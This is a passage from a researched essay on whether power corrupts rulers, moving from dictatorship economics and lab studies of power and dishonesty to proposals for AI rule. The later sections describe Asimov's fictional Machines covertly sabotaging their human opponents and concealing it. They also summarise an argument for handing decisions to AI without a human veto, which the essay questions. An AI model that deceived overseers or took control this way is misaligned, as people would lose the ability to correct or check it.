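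The economist Timur Kuran called the subjects' side of this "preference falsification", which means publicly expressing a view one doesn't privately hold. If everybody does it, opponents of the regime can't tell how numerous they are either, so a government can look solid until shortly before it falls. In 1968 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu spoke to tens of thousands of cheering people in Bucharest's Palace Square. In December 1989 he addressed another crowd there, expecting support. He was visibly shocked when people jeered, and he was executed four days later.

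Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turn the problem into a mathematical model. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. If he is popular, the public always cheers. If he is unpopular, the public cheers with a probability *q* that rises with repression. When *p* is the probability that he was popular before anyone cheered, the probability afterwards is

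*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If a ruler has a 30% chance of being popular, cheering raises that chance to 81% in a mild regime where *q* is 0.1, but only to 32% in a harsh regime where *q* is 0.9. A ruler in the harsh regime therefore learns almost nothing from the cheering. He must either call out his security forces, which is expensive and may be unnecessary, or save the money and risk being overthrown.

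The model doesn't fully support Wintrobe's conclusion, because repression also makes it easier to call out the security forces. In a very repressive regime, the ruler calls them out however the crowd behaves, and survives. The Ceaușescu outcome occurs in moderately repressive regimes, where a ruler who probably isn't popular gambles that the cheering is sincere. Gehlbach and colleagues add that partly competitive elections can ease the dilemma, mainly by persuading the opposition that the ruler has real support.

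The ruler in this model has no vanity and updates his beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. He still can't learn whether people support him, because fear makes supporters and opponents speak and act alike. A more intelligent ruler would learn no more from the same cheers. The model also covers only the ruler's survival. For his subjects, the worst case may be a ruler who is both secure and ignorant, since he can go on making the same mistake for decades.

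A ruler could look for evidence that doesn't depend on what frightened people report. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares reported growth with satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows. Martinez found that autocracies report more growth than democracies for the same increase in light. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), he reports that the gap widens in years of low growth and before elections, and that differences in economic structure, electrification or statistical capacity don't explain it.

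This is strong evidence of exaggeration, but it doesn't show who is deceiving whom. A dictator may order the false figures himself and know the true ones, or his officials may be deceiving him as well as the public. A ruler who demands good figures can also give his officials a reason to deceive him. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* says that the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because the results were unsatisfactory. Anyone who later had to report bad numbers to the same government would have known about the executions.

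### How much difference one ruler makes

Comparing growth under different leaders can mislead, because poor growth may have caused the change of leader. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy. They compared average growth in the five years before and after each death, and tested whether the changes were larger than those the country usually experienced.

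After leaders died, the variance of changes in economic growth was 31% greater than normal. This implies that replacing a leader with one who is better by one standard deviation (a typical gap between leaders) raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect came from autocrats, for whom the figure was 2.1 points, while deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The effect was also stronger where autocrats ruled without political parties or a legislature. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after he died.

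So individual autocrats matter, but this doesn't mean that countries should look for a good one. Growth was about as likely to fall after a leader's death as to rise. Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, disputes the popular idea that a wise dictator is the fastest way out of poverty. Most growth miracles have happened under autocrats, but that doesn't mean autocrats usually produce miracles. For example, if 10 of 100 autocracies and 1 of 50 democracies had a miracle, 10 of the 11 miracles would have happened under autocrats, but 90% of autocracies would have had none.

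Easterly also finds that differences between autocrats explain less than half of the variation in growth in most of his tests, because growth varies so much from year to year under a single autocrat. Some of those differences are also luck. In data on 150 countries, average growth under individual autocrats had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, but a simulation in which leaders had no effect produced one of 4.0. He doesn't dispute that Jones and Olken found a real effect, but he argues that it fades too quickly to explain a success like Singapore's, since about 65% of a country's deviation from world growth after a leader's death disappears over the next five years. Easterly and Pennings conclude in *Shrinking dictators* that average growth during a leader's time in office is mostly uninformative about the leader's contribution.

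The evidence that autocrats harm growth is stronger than the evidence that they help it. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) examined leaders in 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 and counted the autocrats whose growth was so far above average that luck alone would produce it only 2.5% of the time. These made up 3.3% of autocrats, which is statistically indistinguishable from luck, while 6.8% had equally unusual bad growth. The successful autocrats mostly took office when growth was already under way, whereas growth fell after the unsuccessful ones took office.

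Rizio and Skali treat their figure for successful autocrats as an upper limit on how many are benevolent, because selfish rulers sometimes promote growth too. That inference seems hasty, since a benevolent ruler could fail to produce growth through bad luck or incompetence, or could care more about health than income. Their result is better evidence of how rarely unchecked rule brings prosperity than of the rulers' motives.

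### When one person controls the regime

Autocracies differ greatly in how much one person dominates them. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party governed for decades under a succession of presidents, while Mobutu's government was hardly separable from Mobutu himself. Geddes, Wright and Frantz argue in *How Dictatorships Work* that formal rules are a poor guide to this dominance, so they collected data on how dictators make decisions in practice. Their index of personalism includes measures of a ruler's ties to the security forces and his relationship with the ruling party. In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues found that repression increases as power becomes more personal. The causation may also run the other way, since a ruler who already plans a crackdown has good reason to take personal control of the police first.

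In *The Personalist Penalty* (2025, revised January 2026), Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu asked whether personal rule also harms the economy. In the raw data for 1961 to 2010, growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.3% in autocracies with working institutions and 1.4% in personalist ones. Over fifty years, one extra percentage point of annual growth makes a country 64% richer than it would otherwise be. The researchers then compared countries before and after changes of regime, allowing for earlier income trends and fixed differences between countries.

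Institutionalised autocracies did about as well as democracies in all seven main tests, while personalist regimes did significantly worse in three. Neither of the two tests using the measures by Geddes and colleagues found a significant penalty for personalist rule, although one of those measures usually did show a penalty with other sources of income data. Researchers disagree about which regimes are personalist, and the available measures correlate only weakly and classify even Mao's China differently. The penalty is therefore plausible but far from certain.

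Its causes are also unsettled. By one measure of personalism, personalist regimes had less private investment. By another, they had lower school enrolment and higher child mortality, as selectorate theory predicts for rulers with few supporters. Blattman and colleagues also suggest, without testing it directly, that such rulers decide with poor information and choose subordinates for loyalty instead of competence.

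### Whether rulers get worse with time

If power gradually corrupts, a country should usually benefit more from the death of a ruler who has held power for twenty years than from the death of one who has held it for three. Jones and Olken tested this with Acton's maxim in mind, and found that a leader's time in office did not predict how growth changed after his death. This is some evidence against slow corruption. But the study covers only 57 deaths, growth is a crude measure of whether a ruler serves his people, and a ruler's growing competence could hide the effects of his growing selfishness. The test also can't detect corruption that happens soon after a ruler takes office.

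Other evidence on long rule is mixed. Jones and Olken cite work by Christopher Clague and colleagues, which found that property and contract rights tend to improve the longer an autocrat stays. That fits the economist Mancur Olson's idea of the "stationary bandit", who protects the economy because he expects to go on taxing it. But Easterly cites Stephen Haber, who pointed out that many long-lived autocrats seized a great deal of property. Rizio and Skali mention a study which found that Russian regional governors behaved more corruptly as the expected end of their terms approached. The governors had less to lose by then, which could explain their behavior even if their character hadn't changed.

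A ruler's incentives can also change early in his rule. According to Bueno de Mesquita, autocrats are more likely than democratic leaders to lose power in their first couple of years and less likely to lose it after that. A new autocrat therefore has reason to imitate a democrat until he is secure. As with Tiberius, his later cruelty could look like a change of character even if his aims had never changed.

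Long-serving rulers can be more ruthless than new ones simply because ruthless rulers are more likely to stay in power. Imagine 100 new dictators, half ruthless and half mild, whose characters never change. If 40 of the ruthless ones and 10 of the mild ones are still in power ten years later, the proportion who are ruthless has risen from 50% to 80%. Someone who compared these survivors with new dictators might wrongly conclude that power had corrupted them.

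Natural deaths don't solve this problem, because they randomize when a ruler leaves but not how he or his successor was chosen. To separate the effects of power from the effects of who gets it, researchers would need to give power at random to people who hadn't sought it and compare them with similar people who received none. Nobody can do that with a dictatorship, but psychologists can do it in a laboratory with much smaller amounts of power.

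## Laboratory experiments on power and dishonesty

Psychologists who randomly assign power usually give people some control over a stranger's pay or workload, seldom for more than an hour.

### Managers and prison guards

The psychologist David Kipnis published an experiment called *Does Power Corrupt?* in 1972. MacLellan (2013) describes it and an attempt to repeat it in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*. Kipnis had 28 business students manage workers they couldn't see. Half the students could change the workers' pay or transfer them, and the other half could only persuade them. The workers were imaginary and their output was fixed in advance, so any difference in how the managers judged them came from the managers.

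Managers with these powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 16% of them. Using the powers was hardly corrupt, since the managers had them for that purpose. But they also rated their workers lower than managers without powers did, and the more often they had tried to influence workers, the lower they rated them. Managers without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation. When Kipnis asked the managers whether they would like to meet their worker over a coffee or a coke, 79% of those without powers said yes, compared with 35% of those with them.

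Some of this contempt could arise without any passion. If a manager offers a bonus and the worker speeds up, the manager can reasonably suspect that the money was the cause. Even a perfectly calm manager who kept offering bonuses would never find out whether the worker would have worked as hard without them.

However, the experiment was very small, with 14 managers in each group, so 79% and 35% represent 11 and 5 managers. MacLellan could find no published replication, and his own pilot study had only seven participants. He concluded that the managers with powers hardly ever used them, but he counted only threats of punishment. All four of them offered their workers a raise, so on this point his result is closer to Kipnis's than he suggests. He saw no clear difference in how managers with and without powers judged their workers, but seven people are too few to reveal one.

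Philip Zimbardo's 1971 prison experiment at Stanford University is more famous but weaker evidence. Zimbardo randomly assigned healthy students to be guards or prisoners in a basement. The guards forced prisoners to do push-ups and sleep on concrete, and he ended the planned two-week study after six days. Many people took this as proof that power makes ordinary people cruel. Thibault Le Texier's *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), based on archival research, reported that the experimenters had told the guards how they wanted prisoners treated and had taken much of the prison regime from a student's earlier project. The guards' behaviour may therefore be better evidence of obedience to experimenters than of the effects of power.

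### Leaders who divide money

The strongest evidence that power makes people more selfish comes from *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues. In two experiments at a Swiss business school, they gave students real control over other students' money. In the first, they randomly made 162 of 478 students leaders. Each leader decided once how to pay one or three anonymous followers, who were in the same room and had no say.

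By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 by making the follower lose 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which was to gain 150 points by making the follower lose 180. Leaders with one follower and three options chose to harm the follower 39% of the time. The figure was about 60% for leaders who had either more followers or more options, and 78% for leaders who had both.

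Part of this increase may have little to do with corruption. Leaders with three followers could spread the 60-point loss among them, so that each lost only 20, which is easier to excuse. The fourth option tripled the possible gain. It also meant that two of the four options were harmful, instead of one of three, so even leaders who chose at random would have looked more corrupt.

The second experiment is more convincing because it compared leaders' conduct with a standard they had helped to set. Before anyone became a leader, the researchers asked all the students what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% chose the harmful option, and the researchers told everyone the result. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each. After the first five, 72 randomly selected leaders received two extra followers, and after ten they received a more harmful and more profitable option. Power increased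 corruption, most of all among leaders with high baseline testosterone. Leaders who scored high on a personality test of honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

The researchers assigned power but only measured testosterone, so something else that accompanies high testosterone could explain its apparent effect. Mead et al. (2018) proposed that power makes people with high testosterone narcissistic, and in particular makes them feel entitled.

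Bendahan and colleagues describe the leader's choice with an equation for how much satisfaction, *U*, the leader gets:

*U* = *L* + *lx* − *θ*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *L* is what the leader starts with, *x* is the amount the leader takes, and *l* is the gain from each unit taken. The norm allows the leader to take up to *n*. Each unit beyond that causes discomfort *θ*, which the researchers assume falls as power *p* increases. If each unit is worth 5 points and causes 6 points' worth of discomfort, the leader stops at the norm. If power reduces the discomfort to 4, the leader takes everything available.

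In this model, power changes the leader's motives. But the experiments didn't measure discomfort, and a leader whose motives never changed could behave in the same way. For example, a leader might feel guilt worth 100 points whenever he broke the norm, however much he took. He would follow the norm when breaking it would gain him only 50 points, and break it once he had enough power to gain 150.

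Other experiments also suggest that power brings out dispositions people already have. Bendahan and colleagues report that DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that people with a weak moral identity, meaning that being moral mattered less to how they saw themselves, acted more in their own interest after receiving power. MacLellan describes a 2001 study by Serena Chen and colleagues in which students divided work between themselves and an absent partner. Those who thought of relationships as exchanges left more of the work to the partner, while those who felt responsible for other people's welfare took on more themselves. *Power as Active Self* develops this into a general account in which power magnifies whichever of a person's dispositions and goals are active at the time.

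### Dominant people and powerful positions

If power mostly reveals character, it matters what sort of people obtain it. In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) studied dominance, the tendency to get one's way through force and assertiveness, in five studies with 1,366 participants. In one study, 204 students threw a die twice in private and received one raffle ticket for each point they reported. More dominant students tended to report higher totals, though the correlation was modest, at about 0.26. Dominance doesn't affect how a die lands, so some of these students were presumably lying.

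In another study, 179 employees reported the total of five throws of a virtual die. They needed 14 to qualify for well-paid extra work, but the researchers had fixed the total at 12. About 35% claimed to have reached 14. Managers and supervisors were more dominant than other employees and more likely to lie. When the researchers took dominance into account, the link between power and lying was no longer statistically significant. A survey of 664 people about breaking Covid-19 rules produced the same pattern.

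Kim and Guinote conclude that powerful people may be more dishonest because of who gets power, not because of what power does to them. Their results support this less strongly than it sounds, because taking dominance into account reduced the estimated effect of power by only about a sixth in both studies, though the effect was no longer statistically significant. The surveys also can't rule out that years of managing people made the managers more dominant.

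Kim and Guinote's experiments with randomly assigned power are better evidence that a little power doesn't automatically corrupt. In one, 141 students worked in pairs as the manager and assistant of an art gallery, and the manager's evaluation decided the size of the assistant's possible prize. The experiment measured attitudes to cheating, because hardly anyone had cheated in a trial run. Students who had scored high on dominance a week earlier liked managing and disliked assisting, which fits the idea that such people seek power. They were also more willing to excuse dishonest shortcuts. But managers as a group were slightly less willing to excuse them than assistants were. Kim and Guinote suggest that the managers' status may have made them feel responsible.

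Another experiment, with 178 working adults, did measure cheating. Half wrote about a time when they had power over someone, and half about a time when someone had power over them. They then reported how many of six puzzles they had solved, with a small bonus for each, but only three of the puzzles could be solved. Remembering having power, rather than being under someone else's, made no detectable difference to how much people cheated.

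### Approach and inhibition

Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the main psychological explanation of such effects in 2003. According to their approach-inhibition theory, powerful people have plenty of resources and face little interference. This activates a psychological system for pursuing rewards, so they notice opportunities and act on them. People without power face more threats, which activates a system for avoiding punishment, so they watch for danger and hold back.

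In a well-known experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, people who had just recalled having power were more likely to move a fan that was blowing cold air in their faces. The same loss of inhibition could lead someone to help a stranger before anyone else does, or to take money from a shared account. The theory therefore explains why power might make people act on their desires, but their actions still depend on what those desires are.

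*On power and its corrupting effects* (Tobore, 2023) reviews many studies that link power to disinhibition, overconfidence and reduced compassion. It is useful for finding these claims but does little to separate strong studies from weak ones. For example, it cites the finding that standing in a powerful posture raises testosterone. A larger replication found no such effect, and Dana Carney, the lead author of the original study, has since said she doesn't believe the effect is real.

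The theory mostly concerns human emotions, but part of it would also apply to an agent that simply weighs costs against benefits, because such an agent will find more actions worth taking when penalties disappear.

### How well the findings hold up

Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, to test whether giving people a temporary sense of power changed how much they helped, donated or cooperated. They found no significant overall effect. This is the most important evidence against a simple version of Acton's maxim. Effects also averaged close to zero in experiments that assigned people to powerful roles, so weak methods alone don't explain the result.

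Large effects in opposite directions can average to zero, and some individual results were very large. The biggest differences depended on whether others could see what participants did. Powerful participants were more generous than powerless ones by 0.75 standard deviations in public and less generous by 0.37 in private, although the margin of error for the private estimate just includes zero. Power also increased generosity when the request appealed to the giver's self-interest, but not when it appealed to altruism.

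Glaucon, who told the story of the ring, would have predicted something like this. But the public result rests on only ten effects, and four of them, including the three largest, seem to come from two experiments that were each counted twice, once from an unpublished thesis and once from a published paper. The evidence for this is that the sample sizes and proportions of women match exactly. The other six effects average about 0.6, so powerful people probably do behave better in front of an audience, but by less than the headline figure suggests. The list of results also contains several negative effects whose margins of error are entirely positive. These may only be presentation errors, but they are another reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

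Many experiments in this field, including those behind 66 of the 106 results, made people feel powerful by having them recall or imagine an experience of power. This is a kind of priming, in which researchers try to influence behaviour by bringing an idea to mind, and priming studies have replicated very poorly. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, examined 70 close replications of priming experiments of all kinds. Of the 18 that involved an author of the original study, 12 succeeded. The other 52 all failed, with an average effect of almost exactly zero.

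Burgmer and Englich (2012) found that people putted golf balls much better after recalling a time when they had power. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) tested this method again in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, using golf and other tasks with 603 people. They found an effect about an eighth as large, which was not clearly different from zero. The experiments didn't measure honesty, but many experiments on corruption use the same method.

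Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) defend the method in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, arguing that recalling power works only if the memory comes easily. Someone who struggles to remember ever being in charge may conclude that he isn't very powerful. In one of their experiments, 100 Americans recalled having or lacking power and then said how acceptable it would be to speed when late for an appointment. Recalling power had no significant effect on average, but it made speeding seem more acceptable to people who found the memory easy to retrieve.

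This could explain some failed replications, but it also implies that there may be no average effect to replicate. Lammers and colleagues acknowledge that people who easily remember having power may also have more of it in ordinary life. They therefore ran another experiment that made recall easy or hard by asking for two memories or eight, but it measured confidence, not ethics. So there is still little reason to trust dishonesty experiments that rely on recalled power. The Swiss experiments don't have this problem, because their leaders had real power over real money.

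### Would secure power make people kinder?

All of this evidence concerns limited power, and absolute power might be different in kind. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, argues that it would be. The essay imagines one person in control of an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argues that past rulers did terrible things mainly because they feared rivals, wanted resources or believed false reports, whereas a ruler with a superintelligent servant would have no rivals to fear, could make everybody rich while giving up almost nothing, and could always get honest advice. Since most people wish others more good than harm, the essay predicts that such a ruler would behave well and become a better person over time.

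The author estimates a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome and accepts a 1–10% risk of a truly horrible one. Without calling this arrangement safe, the author claims that one such ruler would be less dangerous than many competing people with equally powerful machines.

Its author says that psychology supports the argument indirectly, and some evidence supports part of it. Tobore cites research in which people with power became more aggressive when they felt incompetent, and more confrontational towards subordinates when they felt threatened. Chief Learning Officer's *Power Corrupts, Especially When It Lacks Status, New Study Shows* reports that people with power but little status tended to demean others. The gallery managers in Kim and Guinote's experiment had both status and power and were less inclined than their assistants to excuse cheating.

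These findings suggest that insecure power is worse than secure power, but they don't show that secure power is better than no power or that it improves anyone's character. If a threatened boss humiliates his staff ten times a year and a secure boss does it four times, security helps, but both may have done it less before they were promoted. None of the studies described here or in the essay followed people with secure power to see whether they became kinder.

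The experiments with Swiss leaders come closest to testing the argument. The leaders were anonymous, had no rivals, and controlled followers who could neither refuse nor retaliate. They were perfectly secure for the length of the game, yet they still took more when they had more power. The author could fairly answer that they wanted money, whereas someone with a superintelligent servant would already have everything money can buy. So the experiments count against the claim that security is enough, but they provide little evidence about security combined with unlimited wealth.

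Unlimited wealth wouldn't remove every reason to mistreat people, though. A ruler might want admiration or obedience, or want everyone to share his religion, and no amount of wealth guarantees any of these. Robespierre, for example, didn't use terror to get rich. One reader of the essay objected that a person who hurts others for a small profit is already bad, whatever he would do without the profit. The author replied that most powerful people still have more empathy than sadism, and that this is all a good future requires on average. That may be right about sadism, but a ruler with none could still do great harm by caring more about his own projects than about the people in their way.

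Research quoted in *Notes on the Psychology of Power* suggests that people who feel powerful care less about social disapproval, which weakens the hold of social norms. A secure ruler would have even less reason to care. According to the essay, he would hear criticism and ask his machine whether it is fair, but nothing would make him ask, and he could order the machine to flatter him. A comfortable person can also put off moral reflection for a very long time.

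*Power corrupts, but control doesn't* distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, and concludes that only the first corrupts. If that is right, much of the benefit of security might come from personal control, which people can have without ruling anyone. The imagined ruler would have complete control over his own life and complete power over everyone else's, and no experiment has tested that combination.

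### From a few minutes to a lifetime

Of the six routes from power to bad rule, these experiments best support disclosure. People with different characters often respond differently to the same power, and the powerful seem to behave worse in private than in public. The experiments give moderate support to selection, since dominant people prefer powerful roles, hold more of them and cheat somewhat more. The evidence that power changes motives is weaker. It comes mainly from the Swiss experiments, and greater temptation acting on a fixed character could also explain their results. Experiments on excuses bear on self-justification, but the gallery managers made fewer excuses than their assistants. The experiments hardly test dependence on supporters or isolation from criticism, because leaders who divide money for 15 minutes don't need to pay supporters to stay in power and have no courtiers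 shielding them from criticism.

Laboratory results can't simply be scaled up to predict how a dictator would behave. If leaders harm their followers 39% of the time with a little power and 78% with slightly more, it doesn't follow that a dictator would do so all the time. A lifetime of power could be much worse than an experiment, because flattery accumulates and each abuse makes the next easier to excuse. It could also be better in some ways, because a ruler may come to feel responsible for people he has governed for years, while a student in an experiment will never knowingly meet an anonymous follower again.

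Laboratory experiments also can't give anyone absolute power. They can make some participants more powerful than others, but the experimenter chooses who has power, decides what they may do with it and takes it back at the end, and the participants know this.

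## Proposals to put a machine in the ruler's place

Aristotle's advocates of law hoped to keep passion out of government, but people still have to apply the law. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) thought modern bureaucracy had partly solved this problem by changing how those people work. Later writers imagined replacing them, and by 2026 some were seriously proposing that artificial intelligence should make most of the important political decisions.

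### Weber's official and Dubarle's governing machine

In *Economy and Society*, Weber describes the ideal official as working *sine ira et studio*, "without anger or partiality". The official earns a fixed salary, follows written rules and does not own his post, so a taxpayer's bill depends on her income and not on whether the tax collector likes her. Weber thought bureaucracy worked best when it excluded love, hatred and everything else that can't be calculated.

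Such an official still needs somebody to tell him what to do. In the lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber said that an official who has failed to talk his superiors out of an order should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. He also observed that an occupying army can keep a conquered country's bureaucracy running by replacing only the people at the top. Weber's official has the temperament that people now hope for in a machine ruler, but Weber thought good officials made poor leaders, because political leaders have to take a stand and answer for it personally.

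In December 1948 the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the newspaper *Le Monde*. He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine, that would collect information about things like production and markets, predict people's likely reactions, and work out the state's best move as if politics were a game. The machine would make up for the human brain's inadequacy in politics, a different failing from corruption. It would make the state always the best-informed player, which could then offer everyone else a choice between ruin and cooperation.

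Dubarle described this machine without recommending it. He saw that predictions about people become unstable when people respond to them. If the machine forecasts a wheat shortage and farmers hear about it, they will plant more wheat and the forecast will be wrong. He thought the system could be stable only if most people were too ignorant to react, or if they willingly left their decisions to a privileged few. The masses might then be statistically happy in a world "worse than hell for every clear mind".

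Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. The real danger, he thought, was that some people would use it to control the rest. His claim about crudeness is now out of date, but his worry about who operates the machine still applies. Wiener added that a decision-making machine that couldn't learn would follow its instructions literally, as in the story of the monkey's paw, where a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. A machine that could learn would avoid some of these mistakes, but nothing would oblige it to make decisions that people could accept.

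### Machines that protect humanity from itself

In Isaac Asimov's story *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), computers called the Machines plan the economy of a peaceful world. Formally they only give advice, but managers nearly always follow it. Stephen Byerley, the world's chief administrator, notices small errors that shouldn't happen, such as a steel surplus of 20,000 tons and a two-month delay to a canal in Mexico. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement are disobeying the Machines' instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that the Machines allow for disobedience and are causing the errors themselves. Each error costs an opponent of the Machines some influence and does little harm to anyone else.

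Asimov's Machines have no ambition, but they have one overriding rule, which is not to harm humanity or let it come to harm. They reason that humanity would suffer without them, so members of the movement that wants to get rid of them must lose influence. The Machines tell nobody, because the truth would hurt people's pride. Robespierre reasoned in much the same way about the enemies of the republic, although the Machines only take away their opponents' jobs. The story illustrates how self-justification could work without passion, though it can't show what real machines would do.

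In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "sovereign" for a machine that rules openly. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-term goals and acts on its own authority. Bostrom distinguished it from an oracle, which answers questions, and a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A genie told to end hunger in one province would stop when it had finished, whereas a sovereign would decide for itself what to do next.

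Bostrom saw an advantage in a sovereign, though it may sound like the most dangerous of these systems. Whoever operates an oracle or a genie gains its power and may abuse it, which was Wiener's worry. A sovereign that was already running would be safe from hijacking by its operator, but for the same reason its makers would have to get its goals right at the first attempt.

Smith (2015), in *Tools, Oracles, Genies and Sovereigns*, thinks AI should do administrative work under human command, but that people should not build an AI sovereign. His case for AI in government rests on "agency costs", the losses people suffer when someone who is supposed to act for them serves himself instead. If a minister pays his cousin $12 million for a bridge that a rival firm would have built for $10 million, the agency cost is $2 million. Smith expects that even fairly simple AI could do the work of government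 at very low agency cost. He hopes that people could control tools, oracles and genies, but doubts that anyone could control a sovereign.

### Letting the machine work out what people want

Anyone who builds a sovereign has to decide what it should aim at. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested giving it a procedure for finding out, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. He began with a simple case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Somebody who knows this and wants to help Fred will give him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew more.

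Yudkowsky's proposal extends this to everyone and to much larger questions. The machine would predict what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wished to be. It would then act on the wishes that most of these improved people shared. Suppose 95 in 100 of them wanted to abolish a certain disease, but opinion was evenly divided on whether people should live for a thousand years. The machine would abolish the disease but wouldn't impose an answer about lifespans.

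This is a serious attempt to address the problem of a perfectly consistent ruler with a bad goal. The makers wouldn't have to solve ethics themselves or fix the morality of their own time forever. If slave-owning Athenians had built a machine to enforce their values, slavery might have been permanent, whereas a machine that followed the values they would have held with more knowledge and sympathy might have freed the slaves. Yudkowsky also hoped that a procedure that favoured nobody would give people less reason to fight over who built the machine.

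The makers would still have to choose whose wishes to count, what makes a person's thinking better, and how much agreement is enough. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, rejects the idea because he thinks each person is a coalition of wills struggling for control, with no coherent will to extrapolate. If he is right, the result might depend on where the machine started. A farmer could end up wanting different things depending on whether they first learned more about animal suffering or about rural poverty, and would count as better informed either way.

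### The case for handing over power to reflective AI

These ideas were mostly thought experiments until people began to expect superintelligence soon. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who said he didn't prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI but couldn't see any other option. Others do prefer it, and the most detailed argument for it is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought by the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. Its epigraph is the closing exchange of Asimov's story, in which Byerley finds the rule of the Machines horrible and Calvin replies that it may be wonderful.

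Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI could make decisions more virtuously, competently and quickly than people. Evolution shaped humans without regard for morality, while engineers build AI with moral aims in mind, so he sees much less of a limit on how compassionate or scrupulous AI could become. He thinks current models are already nicer and more reflective than people. He suspects that if Anthropic's model Claude were coherent enough to be president, he would usually prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. He is judging systems that mainly answer questions and carry out tasks for people who can switch them off, so his judgement may not hold for a system with a ruler's power.

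His arguments about competence and speed concern a world that already contains superintelligence. In that world, he argues, somebody will have to divide up the resources of space without a wasteful race to grab them, and stop small groups from using new technology to destroy whole civilisations. Some of these decisions may have to be made faster than any human can think.

He doesn't want an AI that preserves present-day values, because almost every past society made terrible moral mistakes and ours probably does too. He also thinks small differences in moral theory could have enormous consequences. A world that is ideal under one theory can be a catastrophe under another. For example, one world might have 1,000 people whose welfare is 10 each, and another might have 20,000 people whose welfare is 1 each. A totalist, who adds up everyone's welfare, prefers the second world, by 20,000 to 10,000.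 A critical-level theorist, who thinks an extra life is good only if its welfare exceeds some level, say 5, scores the first world at 5,000 and the second at minus 80,000.

If there are moral truths, he wants the AI to discover and follow them. If there aren't, he wants it to act like a parliament of the moral views that people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of them would become totalists and a fifth critical-level theorists, totalism would get half the seats and critical-level theory a fifth. He guesses that this compromise would be less than a tenth as valuable as a world that followed the correct morality, but more than ten times as valuable as the world humans would produce by default.

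Whether to hand over power depends heavily on these guesses. Suppose a world run by a successful moral AI is worth 100 and a world run by a failed one is worth nothing. If human control is worth 1, a 2% chance of success is enough to make handing over power the better bet. If human control is worth 50, the chance of success has to be above 50%. If a failed machine could produce something worse than nothing, such as vast numbers of suffering minds, the required chance is higher in both cases.

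Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend handing important decisions to AI at long odds, and he lists six conditions that should be met first. There should be strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, either from good behaviour in important situations where it could have misbehaved or from research that reveals its motives directly. It should be good at philosophy, perhaps better than the best humans in the opinion of professional philosophers. It should be willing to revise its values instead of locking them in, and coherent enough that its preferences change only for good reasons. It should be intelligent enough for the decisions it is given. It should have done well at less important work, such as running a company. Finally, there should be a period when people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

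The condition about philosophy is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. He thinks humans are unlikely to answer the most important moral questions correctly, and expects the right answers to look bizarre to them. But humans would have to judge whether the machine was good enough at philosophy to trust. If it concluded that most of the galaxy should belong to tiny digital minds, philosophers might not be able to tell whether it was right. He promises to address this in later essays.

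He answers the objection that people should keep a veto by saying that letting an amateur veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his play. He is right about chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning, but a veto can be worth having elsewhere even if its holder is usually wrong. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them disastrous, and human overseers block 5 of the disasters along with 50 good decisions. The veto is worthwhile if a disaster does more than ten times as much harm as blocking a good decision. Disasters in government can easily be that harmful, though in chess they almost never are.

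He worries more that a company or government would build an AI to serve itself. His remedies include an international project and acting only on plans that the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorse, with investigators watching for collusion. He would also make an early handoff legally reversible if possible. He is not persuaded by the objection that this would disenfranchise humans, partly because he expects digital minds to vastly outnumber us and thinks human rulers would probably neglect them.

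### Soldiers loyal to democracy and a machine for president

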